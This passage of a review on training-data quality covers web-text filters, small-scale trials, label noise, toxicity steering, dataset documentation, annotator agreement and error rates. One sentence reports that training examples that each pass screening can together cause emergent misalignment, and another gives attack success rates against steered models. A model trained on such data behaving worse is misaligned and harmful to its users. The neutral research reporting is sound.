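| Top-k average logits | Documents for which a reference model has a few strong candidates for each word | 29.2 |
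| fastText classifier | Documents whose words and word pairs resemble those of the "good" set | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier did best, and three of the seven filters did worse than no filtering. Li, Fang and colleagues could not test run-to-run variation thoroughly, so the differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. Better extraction of text from web pages helped at least as much as the best filter. In a separate test with models of the same size, better extraction raised the score from 20.7 to about 24.

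The choice of "good" text also had a large effect. With a seven-billion-parameter model, a fastText classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia gave a score of 35.7, and one trained to recognise a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit gave 37.5. The best choice, at 41.0, combined answers to instructions with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. These texts resemble the question-and-answer format of many benchmarks, which may explain part of the gain. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

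The resulting dataset, usually called DCLM, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model trained mainly on it scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much computing power. Human judgements of quality, however, were of little use for choosing the training text. Similarly, Kreutzer and colleagues' audits had predicted translation scores only moderately well.

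### Removing the bad or finding the good?

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier works by finding web pages similar to the "good" set, as developers often assume. The study used models of 350 million parameters. As the researchers kept a smaller, higher-scoring share of the web text, accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose. But for most choices of "good" set, the models eventually became worse at predicting the "good" text itself, and sometimes did worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

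The explanation lies in how a classifier scores a document x. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents, gives it the score:

s(x) = P_good(x) / (P_good(x) + P_web(x))

Here P_good and P_web are a document's probabilities in the "good" set and in the web crawl. If one document has a probability of 0.004 in both, and another has 0.001 in the "good" set and 0.0001 in the crawl, their scores are 0.50 and 0.91. The second ranks higher although it is less typical of the "good" set, because it is far less typical of ordinary web text. The classifier therefore gives lower scores to the parts of the "good" set that look like the rest of the web, and these parts tend to be less useful for the benchmarks.

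In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier to select the top 20% of the web text as a new "good" set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set had an accuracy of 50.1%. They then used the set to train a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% according to that classifier reached 53.8%. This is weaker evidence against collecting good text than it may seem, because the "good" set was itself filtered web text rather than a curated collection.

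Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should predict even the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty one. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens of some documents, but not when they used datasets that a classifier had ranked from good to bad. The classifier's score seems to measure style and subject more than cleanliness.

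Newer methods choose text during training instead of scoring it once beforehand. *OPUS* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL reached an average score of 41.75 with such a method, compared with 40.29 with random selection, using 30 billion tokens of FineWeb in each case. When the method could choose only from FineWeb-Edu pages with a score of 3, it matched or beat earlier methods that used pages with scores of 4 and 5. This suggests that a page's fixed score does not fully measure its value.

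### When small trials mislead

A trial on a small model is useful only if the dataset that works better there also works better for a large model. Li, Fang and colleagues found that it usually did. Across ten ways of preparing the data, the scores of models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with seven billion. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.96.

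*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this more thoroughly, with 1,050 models of 14 sizes trained on 25 datasets. It measured how often the better of two datasets for a small model was also better for a model with one billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it was no more accurate for the same amount of compute.

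Even very small models predicted the ranking of datasets on the easier ARC questions, but predictions for HellaSwag needed far more compute, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost unpredictable. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests that rankings change most when scores are close together or vary a lot between runs. On most tasks in *DataDecide*, repeated runs on the same dataset could differ by about 2 percentage points, which is more than many filters improve scores. Measuring the probability a model gave the right answer, instead of counting right answers, made several benchmarks easier to predict.

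Training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 Small on DCLM and on a version with stricter deduplication. DCLM did better at one learning rate, and the other version did better at a slightly higher one. The reason is visible in the approximate change in validation loss (the loss on held-back text) after one training step:

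change in loss ≈ −ηa + η²c/2

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and c measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 20, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 4. At η = 0.01, A reduces the loss more than B (0.0090 versus 0.0078), but at η = 0.05, B reduces it more than A (0.035 versus 0.025).

Developers normally tune a large model's learning rate to its data, but most trials use one rate for every dataset. One study ranked 23 datasets using small models at standard rates and again using larger models tuned for each dataset, and the two rankings had a correlation below 0.75. Training the small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate raised the correlation above 0.92. At such low rates, the second term in the formula almost disappears, leaving only the direction. These results may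 not hold for current commercial models, because the largest models in both this study and *DataDecide* had about one billion parameters.

### What the benchmarks favour

A filter may raise scores on school-style questions by removing text on other subjects. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had much more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code than one trained on FineWeb, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. None of the eight benchmarks tests the ability to understand such tweets, so the filter looked like an improvement in the trials.

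Whether FineWeb-Edu or DCLM is the better dataset also depends on the model and the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared them using 350 billion tokens of each. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, while DCLM, which has more conversational text, did better on HellaSwag and commonsense questions. But Li, Fang and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU when they trained seven-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens of each dataset. The model trained on DCLM scored 50.8%, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%.

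Classifiers respond to style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on which of three classifiers scored them, 5–7% of the pages rose from 2 or less to at least 3, enough to pass the filter. That is a large share, since only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens passed originally. The rewriting may have changed some of the content, so style may not explain the whole increase.

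Three people also graded each of 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama, and their grades were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. These were the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Some gains may come from leaked test questions. *DataComp-LM*'s classifier ranks benchmark questions very high, according to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a group of French and English models. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of web pages and a page with a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. *DataComp-LM* had already reported that scores on MMLU and HellaSwag did not fall after detected overlaps with those tests were deleted. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain its results on those two tests, but a search for matching text can miss reworded questions.

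### Noise in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data usually have recorded answers, so researchers can add a known amount of noise and measure the damage. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) did this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (seven billion), which were fine-tuned to judge whether a review is positive, answer questions about a passage, and translate from English to French. It added three kinds of noise to 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. Label noise replaced the recorded answer with a wrong one. Typing noise changed a character in about a tenth of the input words, and grammatical noise introduced errors such as "they is". The table gives accuracy for reviews, F1 for questions and BLEU for translation.

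| Task and model | Clean data | Label noise, 20% | Label noise, 40% | Typing noise, 40% | Grammatical noise, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
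| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did the most harm, and errors in the input did almost none. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because label noise replaces the whole answer while the other two kinds leave most of the input intact. Some results are erratic. Llama-2's score on questions was 79.0 with 20% label noise, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, and GPT-2 improved by more than 8 points with 40% typing noise. Variation between runs probably explains these jumps better than the noise does.

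In the translation task, label noise creates misaligned pairs by replacing the French side with an unrelated sentence. Qwen2 and Llama-2 lost only about 2 points even when 40% of the pairs were misaligned. Mined pairs with a changed name or date may do more harm, because a model can't learn a consistent mistake from random sentences. The study cites work from 2022 in which BERT coped well with artificial label noise but got much worse with realistic, instance-dependent noise. Wu's survey mentions evidence that low or moderate noise can leave step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Removing a kind of noise that a model tolerates will bring little benefit, and the filter will still delete some good examples.

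### Comparing filters with random removal

Deleting examples removes errors but also leaves less data to learn from. To separate these effects, Shevchenko and Bruches compared each filter with randomly removing the same number of examples. They applied confident learning and data-map confidence to three Russian datasets: forum posts labelled with emotions (49,123 training examples), RuCoLA, which labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable Russian (8,524), and TERRa, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (2,337). The table gives the F1 after retraining, averaged over classes, in per cent.

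| Dataset | Filter | Removed | No removal | After filtering | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Confident learning | 3.8% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Emotions | Data map | 9.3% | 93.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| RuCoLA | Confident learning | 18.4% | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| RuCoLA | Data map | 14.5% | 66.4 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| TERRa | Confident learning | 35.5% | 64.4 | 65.8 | 52.3 |
| TERRa | Data map | 11.0% | 64.4 | 64.4 | 58.5 |

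Filtering beat random removal in five of the six comparisons, so the flagged examples were less useful than average. The paper's abstract reports that filtering did better in all six, but on the emotions dataset confident learning was 0.05 points behind random removal. Only confident learning on TERRa improved on training with the full dataset, raising the score by 1.3 points after removing more than a third of the examples. That gain amounts to about four of the roughly 290 examples in TERRa's test set, and each result comes from a single run.

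Filtering can disproportionately remove a rare class, as it did in RuCoLA. Confident learning flagged 1,567 sentences, of which 1,289 were labelled "unacceptable", the less common of the two labels. The data map flagged 1,234, of which 1,160 had that label. Judging acceptability is hard, and a model that has seen fewer unacceptable sentences will be less sure of them whether or not their labels are right. Random removal is an imperfect control because it takes far fewer examples from this class. A better control would randomly remove as many examples from each class as the filter did, to test whether the filter had found errors or mostly picked out the rarer label.

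### When bad data help

Some text that most filters remove can be useful later in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on the same amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data. They then tried to make the models less toxic, mostly by steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and come from an automatic rater. The last column is the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the treatment damages its general ability.

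| Pretraining data | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
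| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. After weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model steered the same way, at almost the same loss. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan text peaked when it made up about 10% of the data and shrank at higher shares.

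The researchers' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions in its activations. A concept that is rare in training overlaps more with others, so suppressing it also disturbs them. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, the overlap for a rare feature fell as the researchers added examples of it.

This evidence covers only one small model and one kind of bad text. The team held the amount of C4 constant, so the models with 4chan text also had more training data. Strong steering reduced the attack success rate to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 10% model, but with 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance. Without steering, attacks succeeded against both models at least 80% of the time. A developer who releases a model without further treatment would still have good reason to remove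 such text.

An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found a similar trade-off. Removing the most toxic 9% of the Pile, a large text collection, reduced a model's tendency to produce toxic text by about 18% and its ability to recognise such text by about 1%.

### Why a dataset is more than the sum of its examples

The value of a document depends on what else is in the dataset, so a curator can't build the best dataset by scoring each document separately and keeping the highest scorers. A clear explanation of fractions adds little to a dataset that already has a thousand of them. In Li, Fang and colleagues' trials, adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to C4 raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding the same sources to DCLM lowered it by 1.2, because there they replaced web text that was more useful for the tests.

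A rule that makes sense for single documents can make the dataset as a whole worse. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web, starting with the newest and deleting from older ones any text they had already kept. In one snapshot from 2013, this deleted about 460 billion tokens and left 31 billion. They also removed the duplicates within the deleted text and trained a model on the result, which did better than a model trained on the text they had kept. As in FineWeb2, pages without copies elsewhere were more often junk, such as advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot gave better models, although it left many more copies in the dataset.

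The proportions of different data sources also matter. *SmolLM2* found that a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM kept nearly all of FineWeb-Edu's advantage on MMLU and ARC while adding more conversational text. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on SlimPajama, a collection from several sources. Changing only how often the model saw each source improved both its MMLU score and its ability to predict text.

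Examples can also be harmful in combination. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that a dataset can make a model behave worse even when each example passes screening on its own.

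## What can datasheets and other documentation establish about quality?

Most people who train a model on a public dataset did not build it, and few will audit the data or run training trials first. Most of what they know about its quality therefore comes from documentation written by its makers. There are several standard formats for this documentation, and some laws now require a version of it.

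### The datasheet

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the makers of datasets do something similar by answering questions in seven groups:

| Group | What the makers explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they created the dataset, and who paid for it |
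| Composition | What the examples are, how many there are, and what errors they contain |
| Collection process | How, when and by whom the data were gathered, and whether the people in them consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | What people have used the dataset for, and what they should not use it for |
| Distribution | Who can get it, and under what licence |
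| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how they announce corrections |

A datasheet is meant to prompt a dataset's makers to reflect and to help users decide whether the dataset suits their purpose. Gebru and colleagues recommend that makers read all the questions before collecting any data, while plans can still change. They did not want software to fill in the answers, because that would remove the reflection.

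They revised the questions over about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded many to discourage a bare yes or no. They also spread the content of one group, the legal and ethical questions, across the other groups because teams tended to skip it.

### Questions about errors

One question in the composition group is directly about quality: "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" A question in the collection group is about whether and how the makers verified data that people reported or software inferred. The maintenance group includes "Is there an erratum?", meaning a published list of corrections.

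Gebru and colleagues wrote example datasheets for two existing datasets. One of these, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains 13,233 news photographs, each labelled with a person's name. Its datasheet answers the question about errors well. It links to a list of known mistakes, including some wrongly matched pairs of photographs, and explains that other names could be wrong because the original news captions were. A user therefore knows what kind of error to expect and where it comes from, but not how many names are wrong.

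The datasheet for *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), a set of Romanian biology exam questions, gives a similar answer. It says that the language model that processed images of exam papers may have made up some text, the official answer sheets may contain mistakes, and some questions may depend on a missing figure. The makers checked every answer by hand and expect the test set to be free of such problems. One more sentence would turn this into an estimate, as in this invented example: "Two biology teachers rechecked 500 random questions and found 15 wrong answers, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.7% to 4.9%)."

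A datasheet's answer to the question about an erratum can be misleading. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) quotes a datasheet whose makers had no erratum yet but promised to create one if necessary. The lack of an erratum could mean that the dataset has few errors, or that nobody has looked for them.

A datasheet can also contain errors. The text of the Labeled Faces datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749, but one of its tables gives 5,649. The text is right, since 1,680 people have more than one photograph and 4,069 have only one. This error is harmless, but an error in a figure that readers can't check against other figures would be much harder to notice.

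Some facts about a dataset are lost if nobody records them when it is made. Gebru and colleagues chose their two examples largely because the makers had documented them unusually well, yet the datasheet for one, a set of film reviews, has "Unknown" for who collected the data, when, and how they validated their tools. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) describes the same difficulty with translation data, where an expert documenting someone else's dataset will rarely know much about its collection and preprocessing.

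### Data statements and data cards

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, with particular emphasis on describing people, including the annotators' backgrounds. An annotator's background matters for quality because a label such as "offensive" is weak evidence if the annotator does not know the dialect. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) found that recent dataset papers still report such details sparsely and inconsistently.

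Data cards are shorter summaries for a wider range of readers, including reviewers and policy staff who may never use the data. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed them at Google over two years, working with 12 teams on 22 cards. Their template, described in *Data Cards* (2022), covers 31 aspects of a dataset.

Readers told Pushkarna and colleagues that "known unknowns" mattered as much as known facts when deciding whether to use a dataset. A good card therefore makes clear whether a missing figure is confidential or unknown. "We did not measure the error rate" is more useful than a blank, which a reader could take to mean that there were no errors. Such candour seems rare. When Pushkarna and colleagues asked experts at their company for examples of exemplary documentation, the experts could not name any, though they quickly came up with bad ones.

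### How fully makers fill them in

Hugging Face's template for dataset cards has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data (including known limitations), and additional information. In July 2022, only 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets (28%) had a non-empty card, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023).

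They then read a random sample of 321 of these cards. About two-thirds had some content in the sections on description and structure, but only 17% had any in the section on creation and 9% in the section on considerations for use. 12% had information about the annotators. Since most datasets had no card, fewer than 3% of the datasets on the site documented any considerations for use.

Eight months later, the site had 24,065 datasets, and 7,433 of them (31%) had a card with text. The share with a card had risen slightly, but the number of datasets without one had more than tripled, from about 4,800 to 16,600. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed all 7,433 cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*.

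Popular datasets were much better documented. Datasets with a card accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Makers may put more work into documenting a dataset that is already popular, so this does not show that a good card attracts users.

The researchers' program counted a section as filled in if it had any content, which is a low standard. In the top 100 cards, the description and structure sections took up 70% of the text and the considerations section only 2.1%. One card on the site includes the warning that "errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected", which is true of almost any large dataset.

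Other sites have similar gaps. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites. The pages described errors, noise or redundancies for 7 of the 25 datasets at the UC Irvine repository, 4 at Kaggle and 2 at OpenML. None of the 100 had an erratum. All 25 OpenML pages, however, had information about missing values. These are easier to find than wrong values because a program can count empty cells without needing a person or model to determine the correct values.

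These counts are several years old, and the number of datasets on Hugging Face grew nearly tenfold after Rondina and colleagues collected their data, so the shares may have changed. In late 2025, however, Peng and colleagues still described such documents as loosely structured and inconsistently adopted. They closely examined ten datasheets and ten similar documents for models, deliberately chosen as good examples, and found plenty of usable information on intended uses and limitations.

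### What a document can and cannot establish

Makers can answer some questions from their own records. Other questions need a measurement, however carefully the makers kept those records.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and when? | Collection records | Trace a sample back to its sources |
| How did the makers filter and process the data? | Their code and settings | Rerun the code on the raw data |
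| Who labelled the data, and with what instructions? | Project records | Have other people label a sample with the same instructions |
| What does the licence allow? | The makers' licence and the terms of the sources | Read the terms for a sample of sources |
| What faults do the makers know of? | Their notes and users' reports | Look for these faults in the data |
| What uses did the makers intend? | Their own statement | Compare it with the content |
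| What is the noise rate? | Judgements of a random sample | Have other judges repeat the check |
| How many pairs are misaligned? | People who know both languages, reading random pairs | Read a new random sample |
| How good is each language? | A separate sample for each language | Read a new sample in that language |
| How does the data affect a model? | Training trials with and without it | Repeat the trials with other models and tests |

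A datasheet can, and ideally would, include measurement results. But a complete account of how a dataset was made does not imply a low noise rate. FineWeb2's documentation describes every step of the pipeline in detail, yet the Slovak part of the dataset still contained a content farm with over a million pages.

Documentation is useful for finding faults. An auditor can use a list of sources to decide where to look for problems such as C4's machine-translated patents, and a description of the filters to identify possible losses such as those from C4's blocklist.

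### A well-documented dataset with little agreement

An August 2026 audit shows how far documentation and label quality can diverge. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined the 25 Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets that developers use to train or test models on harmful content, such as hate speech. For each part, they compared the documentation with the tables in the dataset's paper and, where possible, with the published files.

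One of the best-documented collections was XTREMESPEECH, which contains hateful and other extreme posts from several countries. Its makers published a full data statement and recruited local fact-checkers as annotators, because outsiders might misjudge the posts. The annotators sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Their agreement on the Kenyan passages was only 0.13, the lowest in the audit.

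The statistic is kappa, which measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. For two annotators, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, give Cohen's version:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose each annotator labels half of the passages derogatory, 30% exclusionary and 20% dangerous. If they assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the passages. If they actually agree on 46%, kappa is (0.46 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.13.

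Onuoha and colleagues blame the disagreement on the categories rather than the annotators. They argue that if trained local fact-checkers can't agree on whether a passage is exclusionary or dangerous, people in Kenya may not make that distinction. That is plausible, since the makers designed the scale to compare several countries. But kappa alone can't show whether unclear categories, careless work or difficult passages caused the disagreement.

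Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators choose between "harmful" and "harmless", and each calls 95% of the posts harmless. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so even if they agree on 92%, Cohen's kappa is only 0.16. Free-marginal kappa, which assumes that annotators who guess choose every label equally often, is 0.84 for the same annotations. The audit's two highest figures, 0.75 and 0.66 for Hausa datasets, are free-marginal, so they might be lower under Cohen's formula. Readers can learn little from an agreement figure if the documentation omits the formula and the share of each label.

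Kappa is also not a noise rate, because agreement can be high even when labels are wrong if annotators make the same mistake, as the CIFAR-10N workers sometimes did. Low agreement makes a single annotator's label unreliable, but it does not show which labels are wrong or whether the passages have a single right label.

XTREMESPEECH reports and discusses its low agreement figure. Most of the 25 parts could not have done the same, because only 6 had an agreement figure for the language in question. In one dataset without a figure, repeated labelling was limited for a good reason, to spare annotators from reading more abuse, but this left the labels unchecked.

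The audit also found documentation that did not match the data. The paper for TukaBench describes 986 test prompts in Hausa, but the published files contain 300. The web page for NaijaOffens, another Hausa dataset, lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that does not exist. A developer who read only the documentation would have counted both datasets as available.

In a third case, UbuntuGuard released data with a measured fault. It translated safety policies and conversations into ten African languages and set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30. The Hausa policies scored only 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released them too. It also had one native speaker per language check 20 translated pairs. Even if all 20 pairs in a language were right, up to 14% of the translations into that language could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

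These findings come from a small selection of languages and datasets, and one annotator graded each part. They show that a thoroughly documented dataset can have unreliable labels, but not how often this happens.

### Scoring the documentation

Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets fail as a test of quality because their questions are open-ended and come with no standard for a good answer. Their alternative, DataRubrics, rates a dataset paper on ten dimensions: sources, annotators, novelty, creation, usefulness for a task, annotation guidelines, quality assurance, human languages, other languages (such as chemical notation), and code. For each dimension, a person or a language model chooses from a fixed list of labels and cites the supporting passage.

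To test the system, experts applied it to 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. A second expert reviewed each set of ratings. Winata and colleagues then rechecked 100 data points with the help of answers from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, and found that 26% were still wrong. With a sample of 100, the true rate could be from about 18% to 36%. Many of the errors were human annotations mistaken for machine-generated ones, and the model made similar mistakes.

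The fixed labels are therefore less objective than they look, partly because papers often do not make clear who did what. Readers who cannot tell from a paper whether people or a model labelled the data also cannot judge how well the labelling was done.

It is also unclear whether the ratings relate to quality. Accepted and rejected papers described annotation guidelines about equally often. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that even rejected papers follow the conference's rules. It could also mean that describing guidelines is weak evidence of a dataset's quality, though reviewers reject papers for many reasons besides dataset quality.

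A more basic limit is that DataRubrics rates the paper without examining the data, so its rating would be the same whether 5% or 70% of a dataset's examples were wrong. It would probably give CCAligned credit for the speakers who checked its page pairs, although most of the sentence pairs that Kreutzer and colleagues read were faulty.

### Formats that software can check

Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. NeurIPS has required it for dataset papers since 2025. Programs can use a Croissant file to find and load the data and to check that required fields are present. Winata and colleagues point out that these fields are still descriptive, so a complete file is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

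*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026), a proposed standard for medical images, goes further, with 21 rules that a program can check in seconds. A dataset passes the full set only if it includes files on how well annotators agreed and on who made each annotation. The proposal comes from a company that promotes the standard, and the makers acknowledge that it enforces "that quality is documented, not that quality is good".

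In their own example, Muthu and Shalen converted 100 chest scans to the format, and the result passed all 21 rules even though 11 of the scans had no annotations. Only one radiologist had marked those 11 scans in the original data, too few to form a consensus. An annotation record also passes if it contains only a name and the software used. They argue that such thin records at least let a buyer see what is missing.

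Four well-known medical datasets each met only 20–39% of the 22 requirements in a new standard. Low scores were almost inevitable, because many of the requirements concern file names and folders specific to that standard. The lack of information about individual annotations is more serious, because a user who finds a wrong annotation cannot look for others by the same person.

Standard fields may still improve quality indirectly by changing what dataset makers record. Rondina and colleagues found that information was common where a site had a place for it and almost absent elsewhere. For example, links to papers that used the data appeared for nearly all datasets at Hugging Face and UC Irvine and for none at Kaggle or OpenML. If sites required fields for the error rate and the sample size, more makers might measure the error rate.

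### Publishing an error rate

Few dataset makers publish an error rate. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which about 300 involved human annotators. Only 18% of these reported an error rate, and the median rate was 6%. The share that report one is probably lower among all datasets, since the selection of papers favoured popular datasets.

Most of the error rates came from a sample, and the median sample had 200 examples. No paper justified its sample size statistically. If 12 of 200 examples are wrong, the estimate is 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 examples, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing the confidence interval. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of about 450 gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

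A published error rate needs a definition of an error and a description of the judges, as well as a large enough sample. TACRED is a dataset of relations between people and organisations. Its creators checked 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but chance can hardly explain the gap, because finding about 20 errors in 300 examples gives a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 10%. The two groups must have judged differently or checked different material.

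*SALUS* (2026) is a good example of reporting a fault rate along with how it was measured. The researchers studied BIRD, a test in which a model turns questions into database queries. They reviewed a random sample of 200 of its 1,534 development tasks by hand and found faults in 68, or 34%. From these figures, a reader can calculate that the rate for the full set is probably between 27% and 41%. The researchers also found no significant difference between the sample and the full set in difficulty or in the databases covered.

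The researchers also checked which version of the test the figure applied to. BIRD's makers had revised it in November 2025 after their own manual review, changing 21 of the 68 faulty tasks and leaving 47 unchanged, so at least 23.5% of the sample was still faulty. A datasheet from before the revision would have given an outdated error rate, and the note "manually reviewed" in a newer one would have been true but misleading.

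For multilingual data, the time needed for checking is a serious obstacle. At two hours per 100 lines, the slowest pace in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, checking 500 lines in each of 200 languages would take 2,000 hours. Dataset makers could start with 100 lines per language to find the corpora that are mostly junk.

Dataset makers also have reasons not to examine their data too closely. A high error rate may put users off, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk. An error rate estimated by independent judges would be more convincing, but the judges would have to be paid.

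### What defenders of datasheets say

Defenders of datasheets can concede that datasheets do not measure quality, since nobody designed them to. Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet is not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Its purpose is to make the dataset's creators think about their choices and be accountable for them.

Some evidence suggests that documentation prompts reflection. In Pushkarna and colleagues' case studies, teams that wrote data cards noticed things they wanted to change, such as a high percentage of unknown values. But these teams all worked at one company, with the people who had designed the cards. Nobody compared them with similar teams that wrote no documentation, so the cases do not show that the cards improved the finished datasets.

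The argument about accountability is stronger. Onuoha and colleagues could not have shown that 686 of TukaBench's Hausa prompts were missing if its paper had not given a number. They knew about the poor agreement in XTREMESPEECH only because its makers had published it. A vague document is safer for its makers because it contains nothing an auditor could contradict. Scoring documents by how much they disclose would at least stop rewarding vagueness, while penalising makers for the faults they disclose would encourage it.

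This defence does not help a user who has to choose between two datasets now. A page of honest answers about a dataset's origin gives that user a reason to trust its makers, but the user would learn more about the data by reading a hundred random examples.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers state the types and approximate size of the data and describe the main sources, such as public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, they list the largest web domains, though the requirement is lighter for small companies. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

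The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission's power to enforce it began in August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The template does not require providers to report a noise rate or check quality in each language, so a provider could complete it accurately for a dataset in which half the languages were mostly junk.

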